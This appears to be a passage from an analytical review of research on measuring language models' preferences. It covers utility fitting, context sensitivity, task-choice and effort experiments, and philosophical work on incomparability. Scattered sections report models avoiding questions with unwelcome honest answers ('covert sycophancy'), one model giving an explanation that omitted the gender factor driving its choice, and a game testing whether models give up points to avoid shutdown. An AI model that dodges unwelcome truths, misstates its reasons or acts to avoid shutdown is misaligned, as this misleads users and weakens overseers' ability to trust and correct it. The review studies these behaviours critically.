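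The ranking therefore does not depend on English or on the letter A, at least in these two models. But a high correlation is easier to achieve when the outcomes range from an asteroid strike to a gift of $500,000, and changes that matter can occur despite it. Suppose the utilities under two wordings have a correlation of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 1 under each. A typical outcome then moves by √(2 × 0.05), or about 0.32, between wordings. With the slope of 0.5 from the earlier example of American and Japanese lives, a shift of 0.32 in one curve changes the exchange rate by a factor of about 1.9.

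Answers can also change with the wording when the underlying judgement does not. Earlier research found that language models show a stronger yes-no bias on moral dilemmas than people do. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, points out that "no" in such a question is a verdict, a particular word and usually the last option printed. A model that tends to repeat the last option will therefore appear to disapprove. Huang separated these factors by reversing each of them in balanced pairs of questions, and attributes the bias to order and wording rather than a change in moral judgement. Some apparent instability is thus measurement error, which researchers can correct much as they correct position bias.

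Daniel Paleka, a researcher quoted by Nottingham in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, distinguishes strong preferences from weak ones. A strong preference persists across reasonable variations in context, wording and framing. A weak preference is a statistical tendency that appears in the average of many trials but flips under different conditions. Paleka regards these as the ends of a spectrum. A utility function fitted to one set of prompts cannot show where on the spectrum a preference lies, however well it fits, because the fit doesn't measure whether the preference persists on other prompts.

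Nottingham concludes that utility functions are not a helpful way to think about language models, partly because the models' answers are random and partly because they depend so much on what came before. Randomness alone is a poor reason, since random utility models allow for it. Dependence on context is a more serious problem, because if the tenant prefers the park flat on weekdays and the station flat at weekends, a single utility for each flat cannot describe both sets of choices.

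### Changing the job

The software extracts in *Utility Engineering* were unrelated to the choice that followed, so they gave the model no reason to answer differently. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made the choice part of different writing tasks. They told each of five models that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and that the piece required a choice between A and B. A neutral version contained only the question. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing, but the main patterns also appeared when they had to answer with a single token.

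In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Two of these, democracy and life expectancy, have published measures. The others were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes. For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts. They found a statistically significant difference in 37% of 300 tests, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most, with differences in 33 of its 60 tests, and Llama 3.1 8B changed least, with 15. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but these results are a reason not to assume that the greater coherence of larger models makes their preferences more stable. A model may be very consistent within each context and still rank the countries differently in another.

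The second experiment used 50 outcomes and the Thurstonian method. The broad order across categories of outcome held when the context changed, as it had under translation, but the order within the more subjective categories often changed. The exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47, so a rate of ten lives to one under one prompt might easily be four to one or 25 to one under another.

The models' preferences may not have changed. A freelance writer may praise Brazil in a travel video and Switzerland in a newspaper column because the two jobs call for different things, without any change in her own tastes. Trhlik and colleagues chose jobs instead of personas because a job does not tell the model to be someone else, but a video script still requires the model to write in the first person on the user's behalf.

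The neutral prompt has its own slant, so it does not solve this problem. All five models ranked countries of the Global North higher under the neutral prompt than they did on average, and countries of the Global South higher in the video scripts. Researchers who want to predict what a model will write should measure its choices in the job it will be doing. Finding out what the model values requires a reason for treating one context as authoritative, and nobody has given a convincing one.

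### General principles and particular cases

People often endorse a principle but don't follow it in a particular case. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han tested whether GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash do the same. They wrote 23 general questions, asked each in ten wordings, and compared how often the model endorsed a principle with how often it followed that principle in concrete cases. A model that endorses a principle in nine wordings out of ten but follows it in half the cases has a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to most of the general questions.

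Some of these deviations are less inconsistent than they appear. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then answered that a driverless car should swerve and hit one person to save five pedestrians, but should not swerve if it would hit two. The last answer does depart from utilitarianism, as *Alignment Revisited* reports, but the model had endorsed sacrificing only one life. The general questions also often required a "yes" or "no" answer while the cases required "A" or "B", so biases of the kind Huang describes may explain part of the gap.

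A prompt told GPT-4.1 that it was Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000, and asked whether he preferred a very attractive woman earning $70,000 or an average-looking one earning $90,000. The model picked the more attractive woman. When the prompt changed Peter to Kate and the women to men, the model picked the man who earned more. Asked why, it cited compatibility and didn't mention gender, the only thing that had changed. A model's explanation of its choice can therefore omit the factor that determined the choice.

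Gu, Wang and Han also claim that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply than Gemini's. They base this on a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. If a model endorses a principle with probability p in general and follows it with probability q in particular cases, the divergence is

$$D = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

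The divergence gives more weight to changes that start from near certainty. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 gives a divergence of about 0.51, while a fall from 0.7 to 0.3 gives about 0.34, although the deviation is 0.4 in both cases. The divergence uses only the same two probabilities as the deviation, so it provides no more information about what happens inside the model.

### Sharing a pot of money

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve staff working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied how easily they could change a model's apparent generosity. In their main game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B accepts, they split the pot that way, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. A selfish player should offer nothing. Most of the models offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot, and the researchers estimate that most were more averse to inequality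 than people usually are in such experiments. Cook and colleagues call these revealed preferences, but strictly they are stated preferences, because no money changed hands.

The offers were much less stable when the perspective changed. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1% of the pot when the prompt asked it to advise Player A, about 16% when the prompt addressed it as a player, and about 44% when the prompt told it to assume the role of Player A. The difference between advising and playing is defensible, because an adviser should perhaps look after the client's money. The difference between the last two prompts is much harder to justify, because the model is Player A in both.

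Some of the models' apparent generosity may also come from confusing this game with the better-known ultimatum game, just as Tony's choice of restaurant came from a false belief about Pizza Vesuvio. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% partly by saying that people commonly accept offers of that size. That would be a sensible consideration in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but here Player A loses nothing if the offer is refused.

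Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader may offer an institutional buyer a discount, and if the buyer declines, the trader sells at the full market price. The sums are the same as before, but the models moved towards offering nothing, and the two Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. Cook and colleagues take this as evidence that models' preferences are malleable. But the disguise also changes who receives the money and why, which a fair-minded person would consider relevant. Plenty of people would share a windfall with a stranger and give no discount to a bank, and we would not say that their preferences had changed.

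A job-search problem gave clearer evidence of inconsistency. Each model had to either accept a daily wage permanently or collect unemployment benefit and wait for another offer. Cook and colleagues wanted to infer the model's patience from the lowest wage it would accept. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit, which no degree of patience can justify. A ranking that seems orderly when a model divides money once may not hold in a problem that requires planning.

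### Choices under a persona

Assigning a persona had little effect on most models' offers in the sharing game. Cook and colleagues used 60 invented people, including a 54-year-old secretary from Georgia. The personas explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% in each of the other six models. When Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant, it still offered nearly half and gave an accountant's reasons for doing so.

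The researchers had more success when they altered the models' activations. They recorded the activations produced by pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent", and subtracted one set from the other. Adding multiples of this difference while the model played the game moved its offers towards zero or towards half, depending on the sign. They derived the difference from the currency version alone, so whatever it represents is not specific to one description of the problem.

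Other researchers have used activations to study whether each persona has its own preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes linear probes trained on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. It found a direction in the activations that still tracked the choices when different prompts changed them. An earlier report on Gemma, *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found that pushing the activations along such a direction had only a weak effect on the choices.

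This partly meets the test that representationalists set, because the internal state affects the choice as well as predicting it. It also suggests how a model's preferences can be consistent within each persona but differ between personas. The same machinery may rank the tasks every time, while the prompt determines what counts in a task's favour. Similarly, an estate agent compares flats in much the same way for a student and a retired couple, even though they want different things. Finding the machinery does not establish which of the rankings, if any, is the model's own.

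### Predicting other choices

A ranking is useful only if it predicts something beyond more answers to the same question. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. If there were ten paintings to choose from, guessing would succeed 10% of the time, so the utilities carry over to a different form of question.

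Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. A match between two answers is weak evidence for that, because both could have the same cause. For example, a model trained on far more text about one painting than about the others may name it in the open question and choose it in every pair. Both questions are hypothetical, so the test shows that one kind of stated preference predicts another.

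Trhlik and colleagues note that researchers have also linked fitted preferences to the advice models give and the requests they refuse. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) describes how such comparisons can mislead. A study might find that models which value care highly also behave less harmfully than other models. This would show only a difference between models, and both traits might come from more thorough safety training. To show that a model's ranking predicts its own behaviour, researchers need to compare how the same model treats things it ranks high and things it ranks low.

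### Doing the chosen task

Wang and colleagues tested behaviour more directly by making 20 models perform the task they chose. In the first of three experiments, the models chose between a list of items and one twice as long. The shorter list had 5 to 80 items for most tasks. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing funny meanings for acronyms. For the same amount of text, the models usually chose the shorter list more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This gap tended to be wider in more capable models. Its correlation with a general intelligence index was 0.83 among nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58, which was not statistically significant, among nine that do not reason first.

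Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, and argue that it can't come from a wish to save tokens, since the creative tasks used tokens too. They also find it surprising because developers train models to do tedious work for people. Another explanation is that long tedious lists offer more opportunities for error. A model is more likely to make a mistake converting 160 Roman numerals than converting 80, but a request for a joke has no wrong answer. A model trained to be accurate might therefore avoid the long list even if it had no aversion to repetition. Giving the model a tool that does the conversions reliably would help to separate the two explanations.

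In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They chose from 180 real Quora questions in nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice, and 20 artificial ones that Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions. To create these, they let models write whatever they liked, then had a language model devise questions that would elicit similar writing. Nearly all of the 20 models preferred the leisure questions to every category of real ones. Ethical judgements and product recommendations came near the bottom for every model.

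What models write when given no options predicts which question they pick when given a choice, which makes this a more interesting kind of prediction than the one about paintings. The writing was mostly uniform, with 336 of 400 free essays classified as "contemplative" by Llama 3.3 70B, which did the labelling. However, a language model wrote the leisure questions, and the models also favoured well-written questions in general, so they may have been choosing polished prose over the average Quora post. Contemplative questions written by people would make a fairer comparison.

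The models' preference for contemplation also did not predict what they did with a computer. When Wang and colleagues gave them "free time" with a command line and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly drew mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. So a preference measured in one kind of free activity does not necessarily extend to another.

To find out what made a question attractive, Wang and colleagues labelled a larger set of 514 questions on 15 features and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. They measured the effects in points on the Elo scale used in chess. Questions whose honest answer would probably be unwelcome lost 310 points, so such a question would be chosen over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time. Obscene questions lost 463 points, and questions with a high risk of harm lost 120. Questions that allowed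 a very helpful answer gained 204.

Older models flattered users, and Wang and colleagues think newer ones may have learned to say nothing when the truth would hurt. They call this avoidance of unwelcome truths covert sycophancy. It would matter to users if the model could steer a conversation elsewhere, but most users ask one question and expect an answer to it. The labels also add some uncertainty, because the 20 models did the labelling and their agreement was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A question that one model avoids as an unwelcome truth may, for another, just be hard to answer well.

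The third experiment offered the models professional assignments from 44 occupations. Scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest. Correlations between the models' rankings of industries were around 0.5 to 0.6, lower than the median of 0.79 for categories of question. Wang and colleagues have no explanation for the aversion to real estate, and they could not test the models as they were before their developers trained them to be assistants. Their claim that such preferences emerge without anyone intending them is therefore a reasonable guess that further evidence could overturn.

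### Whether the task gives a model a stake

Economists pay people in experiments according to the choices they make. If someone says she prefers the riskier of two lotteries and then has to play it, a careless or dishonest answer may cost her money. Wang and colleagues compare their design to this. The model receives no money, but it has to do whichever task it picks, so they regard the task as the stake. They say the choices have real consequences for the models and that the models know this.

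The comparison is incomplete because economists know before an experiment starts that people want money, so they can treat it as a stake. Nobody knows in advance whether sorting 160 words leaves a language model worse off. It would if the model disliked sorting, but the experiment is supposed to discover whether it does. The longer list obviously takes more computing, but the models did not pay for that. The research programme that supported the study provided the computing, which cost about $800 in all.

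The requirement still makes the evidence better. If a model has preferences among tasks, it now has a reason to act on them, which it lacks when the prompt offers an imaginary kayak. The model also has to follow its choice with several hundred words of work consistent with it, so the evidence is more than a single letter. But the design cannot create a stake for a model that has no preferences. A program that picks the shorter list by a fixed rule would behave the same way and lose nothing if someone overruled it.

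Wang and colleagues also think that their results are less vulnerable to models' awareness of being tested. A model that recognises a test of honesty can infer which answer will look good, whereas there is no obviously right choice between crossword clues and metaphors. The argument is persuasive for tedium and occupations, but less so for obscene or harmful questions, where any model trained as an assistant could infer which choice its developer would prefer.

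Independent evidence that a model has a stake in an outcome would have to show that what it could gain or lose changes its behavior. For example, it might work harder for an outcome it prefers, or give something up to avoid one it dislikes.

### Working harder for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would make an effort to bring about the outcomes they claimed to prefer. They first needed tasks on which a model could do better by trying. Even the strongest urging did not raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, where the models seem to do their best by default. Four writing tasks left room for improvement: persuasive essays, abstracts for grant applications, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese into English.

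They then ran the usual forced-choice procedure on seven models and fitted utilities to the answers. The results were much like those in *Utility Engineering*. The models preferred more lives to fewer, ranked people above animals, and ranked some nationalities and religions well above others. Next they told each model that it was in a competition and that doing well would bring about a particular outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces of writing, and the researchers counted only unanimous verdicts.

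None of the seven models wrote reliably better on any of the four tasks when the outcome was one it preferred. A larger difference in utility did not help either. The preferred side's win rate changed by an estimated 0.004 per unit of utility (95% confidence interval −0.012 to 0.020). The models wrote no better when they could save 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake.

Other changes to the prompt did improve the writing. Telling the models that the essay was extremely important and that they should take the greatest possible care helped on all four tasks. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" helped with the essays and the grant abstracts. Zhou and Ackerman also measured 59 features of the texts, such as length and the use of rare words, and counted how many moved in the direction the judges liked. With an exhortation, 88% did, compared with 52.5% with a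 preferred outcome, which is about what chance would give.

One objection is that the models did not believe the story. A capable model may realise that no essay competition saves 1,000 lives, and so ignore the prize. Zhou and Ackerman reply that changing the prize in the same prompts can affect the writing. When the prize was clearly harmful, such as funding for a weapon aimed at an ethnic group, some models refused and the rest wrote worse. They add that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning and much more often seemed to believe the story.

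The reply only partly succeeds. A model trained to hold back on anything connected with weapons might write a worse essay whether or not it believed the funding was real, just as many people would feel uneasy writing one even as an exercise. The model has no corresponding trained reaction to saving lives that would make its writing better. The reasoning is better evidence, although a model's account of its choices can omit what caused them, as GPT-4.1's explanation of Kate's choice did. More believable stakes would settle the matter, but they are hard to devise without hinting at the response the researchers want.

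Exhortations led the same models to write better on the same tasks, which is strong evidence that their writing was not already as good as they could make it. But training may have separated effort from preference. Developers reward models for doing good work on whatever the user asks, so a model may put the same effort into every cause unless someone tells it to try harder. Many people work this way. A conscientious translator translates just as well for a client she dislikes, so we can't conclude from her work that she has no opinion about her clients. Zhou and Ackerman did not test people on the same tasks, so we don't know how large an effect to expect from a being that certainly has preferences.

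They conclude that forced-choice utilities do not identify desires that motivate models, and that we should assume models lack such desires until there is evidence otherwise. The experiment supports the first claim for these models and tasks. It is also somewhat reassuring about the unequal exchange rates between lives, because a model that will not write a better essay to save the people it ranks highest is unlikely to make much effort for them elsewhere. But preferences can do harm without extra effort. For example, a model that gives slightly different advice about two charities has acted on a preference, even if it writes equally well about both.

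### Paying a price

A model could also show that an outcome matters to it by giving up something else. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, used a game in which the model tries to earn points but receives a penalty, such as being shut down, if it earns the maximum. A player that cared about both earning points and avoiding the penalty should accept a small penalty for the points, then start to give up points as the penalty grows. This pattern is informative because it requires the model to weigh the points against the penalty, which a simple rule such as "always maximise the score" would not do.

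The researchers tried 48 combinations of model and type of penalty, using models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. About a tenth showed a coherent trade-off, and in just over half the researchers detected no trade-off of any kind. They also compared single final rounds with games that had more rounds to come. A model that avoids shutdown only while it can still win points is protecting its score, but one that also avoids it in the last round may have a preference against shutdown itself.

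These results are much weaker than the orderly rankings that forced choices produce. The game also has the same weakness as the writing competition, because the shutdown is imaginary, like the prize. A model that ignores the threat may be indifferent to shutdown or may simply not believe in it. The threat also concerns the model's own fate, and developers may have trained it to say very little about that. Wang and colleagues used everyday tasks instead of an artificial game, and their models showed much more consistent preferences. But the only thing those models had to give up was the other task. The two experiments therefore do not contradict each other, since a model could rank tasks consistently and still be unwilling to give up anything else for the ones at the top.

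Anthropic tests its models' task preferences and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. In 2025, it asked Claude Opus 4 to choose between pairs of tasks. By far the clearest result was an aversion to harmful tasks, such as designing a deadly virus. The model had weaker preferences for being free to write what it liked and for easier tasks, and no measurable preference between science and the arts. Wang and colleagues note that the cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos report results on just five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. The tests also cover only Claude models. Trhlik and colleagues add that, according to a recent card, the model's choices shift substantially depending on who asks and how.

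Aversion to harm is the only preference that appears in nearly every kind of test. Claude Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks, all 20 of Wang and colleagues' models tended to avoid harmful questions, and Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote worse when the prize was harmful. It is a strong preference by Paleka's definition. It is also the preference that developers train most deliberately, so its strength is better evidence of how well that training generalises than of whether models acquire values that nobody gave them. There is much less evidence that the preferences nobody seems to have intended, such as GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities or the dislike of real estate, persist when the question changes.

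## Indifference and incomparability

When asked to choose between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that it valued the two equally. GPT-4o may instead have had no ranking of them. Economists and philosophers have discussed the difference between indifference and incomparability since the 1950s, and their usual test is to improve one option slightly and ask again. This test is hard to run on a language model because random variation in the model's answers can hide the effect of a small improvement.

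### Two ways to have no preference

The relation x ≽ y means that x is at least as good as y. An agent is indifferent between x and y if both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold. The options are incomparable for the agent if neither holds, which completeness rules out. The agent strictly prefers x if x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not.

Suppose a tenant follows the rule of never taking a flat when she strictly prefers another one on offer. The rule lets her take either the station flat or the bakery flat if she is indifferent between them or if she finds them incomparable, because in both cases she strictly prefers neither. She may toss a coin, take whichever flat the estate agent mentions first, or take the station flat every time. Her choices between these two flats will fit both indifference and incomparability, however often we watch her choose.

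According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), the philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that arbitrary picking is never intrinsically permissible between options that are "on a par", a relation she distinguishes from both equality and incomparability. The paper itself allows arbitrary picking in at least some hard choices. Even if Chang is right about how people ought to choose, an observer who sees only the pick cannot tell whether it was arbitrary.

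Indifference and incomparability have different implications for a third option. Let x⁺ be a slightly improved version of x that the agent strictly prefers to x. If she is indifferent between x and y, then x⁺ ≽ x and x ≽ y, so transitivity gives x⁺ ≽ y. She cannot also hold that y ≽ x⁺, because together with x ≽ y that would give x ≽ x⁺, which contradicts her strict preference for x⁺ over x. She therefore strictly prefers x⁺ to y. If x and y are incomparable for her, this conclusion does not follow, and x⁺ and y may be incomparable too.

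### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers use the same idea to argue that some options really are neither better, worse nor equal. Joseph Raz gave the standard example in 1986, in which someone could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. With a higher salary as the improvement, the argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out in general form, runs as follows:

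1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is not better than the musical career.
4. If the original careers were equally good, the better-paid legal career would be better than the musical career.
5. The original careers are therefore not equally good, and neither is better than the other.

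The fourth premise applies the result about x⁺ and y to how good the careers are. The second is hard to deny if everything else about the job stays the same. The first and third depend on the reader's judgement, and *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) cites experimental evidence that people make such judgements.

Chang, who named the argument, adds two conditions that matter for any experiment. First, all the comparisons must concern the same thing, such as how good each career would be for this person. Other philosophers "sweeten" an option by adding something like a dollar or a beach holiday, which may have nothing to do with the original comparison. Second, the improvement must be large enough to notice. Her example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, judged only by which tastes better to you now. If you can't be sure that a dollop of cream improves the pie, she recommends two dollops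 and some extra cinnamon. If you still find neither dessert tastier, you cannot have found the original two equally tasty.

The argument is older when applied to preferences. Savage hinted at it in 1954 by proposing a small bonus as a test for indifference. R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed another in 1974.

The argument assumes transitivity. Someone could accept the first three premises and still hold that the careers are equally good, by denying that a career better than one of two equals must be better than the other. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (Raleigh, 2023) concludes that the argument gives no reason to reject completeness unless we have an independent reason to trust transitivity more. Many people do trust transitivity more, because someone who violates it can be led to pay for a series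 of swaps that leaves her where she started. But this reliance on transitivity matters for language models, whose answers sometimes violate it.

### Parity and vagueness

Someone can accept that the careers are not equal without calling them incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two things can compare in ways other than "better", "worse" and "equally good". She thinks that some options, such as careers in accounting and skydiving, are on a par.

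Chang's "chaining argument" for parity compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and they work in such different fields that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is more creative than the last sculptor, so the two are comparable. If a small difference in one respect cannot turn comparable things into incomparable ones, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

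Chang's argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's chain relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with", just as the puzzle relies on the vagueness of "heap".

John Broome explains the original examples as cases of vagueness. A man with little hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and Broome holds that "better" has borderline cases too. It may be indeterminate whether the legal career is better than the musical one, and we may wrongly conclude from this that neither is better.

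Broome also argues that if "better than" is vague, no options are incomparable. Suppose we compare the musical career with a series of legal careers, from terrible to superb. The worst are clearly worse than the musical career and the best are clearly better. If the careers in between were incomparable with it, the boundary of that range should be vague. Just below the clearly better legal careers, there would be one that is definitely not worse than the musical career but neither definitely better nor definitely not better. Broome's "collapsing principle" says that if it is false that y is better than x, but not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. The borderline career would therefore be better, and the boundary would be sharp. Broome thinks a sharp boundary is implausible, so he rejects the incomparable range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle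 controversial and cites several proposed counterexamples.

The small-improvement argument alone cannot settle this dispute. Espinoza made this objection in *The small improvement argument* (2008), and Chang accepts that the argument is consistent with vagueness, so she argues against vagueness separately. One of her reasons is that if it were indeterminate what to do, settling the matter arbitrarily would always be rational, and she does not think we can settle a hard choice that way.

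These theories are about which career is better, whereas a forced-choice study is meant to measure which outcome a model prefers. Wlodek Rabinowicz connects the two by defining options as on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either. By that definition, a person may clearly prefer one of two careers that are on a par. An experiment on a model's preferences therefore cannot show whether Chang or Broome is right about value. It could at most rule out indifference, since a small improvement can leave the choice unchanged under both incomparability and vagueness.

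### Utility without completeness

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He doubted that rationality requires an agent to be able to compare every two lotteries, and *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) notes that many people have since defended his view. Aumann proved that, under a suitable continuity condition, some utility function still respects all the preferences the agent has. If she strictly prefers x to y, then u(x) > u(y), and if she is indifferent, then u(x) = u(y). But the converse fails, because u(x) may be greater than u(y) when she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

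The utilities that researchers fit to a model's answers could rank pairs of options that the model has no view about. If GPT-4o had many such gaps in its preferences, a single scale could still agree with every preference it did have.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 how to represent the gaps in an agent's preferences as well, using a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent considers x at least as good as y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high an expected utility as y. The agent strictly prefers x if at least one of those functions also gives x a higher expected utility. The agent is indifferent if every function gives x and y the same expected utility, and the options are incomparable if some functions give x a higher expected utility while others give y a higher one.

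Suppose the tenant's set contains two functions, one that gives most weight to her journey to work and one that gives most weight to being near her mother:

| Flat | Utility, work matters most | Utility, mother matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Station | 8 | 3 |
| Station, slightly lower rent | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| Bakery | 3 | 8 |
| Halfway between them | 5 | 5 |

Both functions favour the lower rent, so she strictly prefers the station flat at that rent to the same flat at the original rent. The functions still disagree about whether it is better than the bakery flat. The station flat would have to improve by at least 5 units on the second scale before she strictly preferred it to the bakery flat.

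Averaging the columns gives a single function of the kind Aumann described, but the result depends on the weights. With 60% of the weight on the first column, the station flat scores 6 and the bakery flat 5. With 40%, the scores reverse. Both averages are consistent with the preferences she has, but neither reveals a preference between the two flats, because she has none.

Under a set of utility functions, the tenant may have to prefer a gamble to a flat even though she prefers neither of the gamble's possible results to that flat. A coin toss between the station flat and the bakery flat has an expected utility of 5.5 on both scales, so she must prefer it to the halfway flat. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proposes an axiom that forbids this. Under the axiom, a gamble should be preferred only if at least one of its possible results is preferred to a possible result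 of the alternative. The paper proves that, over a sufficiently rich range of options, incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both this axiom and the usual independence axiom for lotteries. Dropping completeness may therefore mean also giving up one of these axioms, though both seem reasonable.

Other theories allow gaps in beliefs. Truman Bewley's theory uses a set of probabilities, while *The shape of incomplete preferences* uses pairs, each consisting of a probability and a utility function.

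A random utility model cannot represent the difference between equal value and conflict. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate conflict with a runaway trolley that will hit either your mother or a thousand strangers, and indifference with one that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. They show that a family of models that includes Bradley–Terry reduces all the evidence to one difference in scores, and so treats any indecision as noise between decisive answers. The agonising choice and the trivial one could then both produce an even split.

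*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) argues that small random fluctuations in otherwise complete preferences cannot fully explain people's choices, because people's preferences also change systematically with how the options are presented. Language models show the same kind of dependence when they favour whichever option is labelled "A".

### Separating the two by choice

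In 2006, Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok examined when an observer can tell indifference from what they call indecisiveness. They assume that the observer can see every option an agent would be willing to choose from a menu, not just the one she takes. Under the standard consistency condition, if she is willing to choose x when y is available, then she must also be willing to choose x whenever she is willing to choose y from a menu that contains x.

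An indecisive tenant violates this condition. Offered the station and bakery flats, she is willing to take either. If we also offer the station flat at a lower rent, she is willing to take it at that rent or take the bakery flat, but she is no longer willing to pay the station flat's original rent. Under Eliaz and Ok's weaker condition, she must be willing to take an option if she has treated it as no worse than every option she is willing to choose from those on offer. She has never been willing to pay the original rent when the lower one was available, so she satisfies the weaker condition.

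They prove that choices satisfying the weaker condition can always be explained by a possibly incomplete preference, where the agent is willing to choose any option unless she strictly prefers something else on the menu to it. We can tell indifference from indecisiveness when some third option relates differently to x and to y, as the cheaper station flat does. If every other option relates to x and y in the same way, we cannot tell from her choices whether she is indifferent or indecisive.

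The result depends on knowing every option the agent would accept, and each answer to a forced-choice question shows only one. Researchers can repeat the question and treat both options as acceptable if the model sometimes chooses each. But a model with a fixed way of breaking ties will always choose the same option, which would look like a preference.

Gaps could also make an agent lose money. Suppose the tenant has the station flat at the lower rent. She has no preference between it and the bakery flat, so she agrees to swap. She also has no preference between the bakery flat and the station flat at the original rent, so she swaps again. She now has the same flat she started with at a higher rent, which is strictly worse.

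In papers published in 2001 and 2005, Michael Mandler distinguished psychological preferences, which may have gaps, from revealed preferences, which have none because the agent always chooses some option. He showed that gaps need not lead to loss if the agent keeps what she has unless she is offered something she strictly prefers. The tenant would then refuse the first swap. She would strictly prefer whatever she accepted to what she gave up, so if her preferences are transitive, she could never end up with something she considers worse than what she started with. She does not have to remember earlier swaps to follow this rule.

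Her choices could still look irrational. She would keep the station flat at the original rent rather than swap it for the bakery flat, and keep the bakery flat rather than swap it for the cheaper station flat. But she would take the cheaper station flat over the same flat at the original rent. An observer who ignored what she already had would record a cycle, although nobody could exploit it. A few cycles in a language model's answers therefore do not show that it would lose anything by acting on them. Most forced-choice prompts do not specify that the model already has one of the options, so it cannot follow Mandler's rule.

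### Whether "always A" means indifference

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model uses "always pick A" or "always pick B" to express indifference. If a model answers "A" ten times with x listed first and ten times with y listed first, its answers count as ten choices of x and ten of y, so the utility model treats the two as equally good.

The researchers' main evidence is that fitted utilities predicted held-out answers markedly better when they combined the answers from both orders. We would expect this improvement whatever caused the model to give the same letter in both orders. Suppose a model ranks 70% of pairs perfectly and answers "A" on the rest regardless of the content. If each pair appears in one random order, the answers on the remaining 30% depend only on which outcome came first. No utility function can be expected to predict more than half of those answers,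 so its expected accuracy cannot exceed 70% + 15% = 85%. Combining both orders turns them into even splits, which improves the fit. The calculation is the same whether the model is indifferent between the outcomes in those pairs, cannot rank them, or ignored them.

The car example is better evidence against a mere letter habit, because GPT-4o stopped repeating "A" when the sum was much larger or smaller. Buchanan and Foster provide some further support, reporting that the models in their portfolio experiments showed position bias only when the two portfolios were identical. An investor has no reason to prefer either of two identical portfolios, so the models seem to use a fixed letter to break at least some genuine ties. But a model that does this for ties may also do it for options it cannot rank.

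A letter habit can also hide a real preference. Suppose the content of x gives its letter a lead of 1 over the letter for y, and "A" always gets a bonus of 4. At temperature 1, the softmax formula gives "A" a probability of 99.3% when x is listed first and 95.3% when y is. The model therefore chooses x 99.3% of the time in the first order and 4.7% in the second, for an average of 52%, compared with 73% without the bonus. With ten answers in each order, more than half of such experiments would produce only "A" answers, and researchers would record a perfect tie. Estimating the bonus separately, as Wang and colleagues did, could recover the preference with enough answers.

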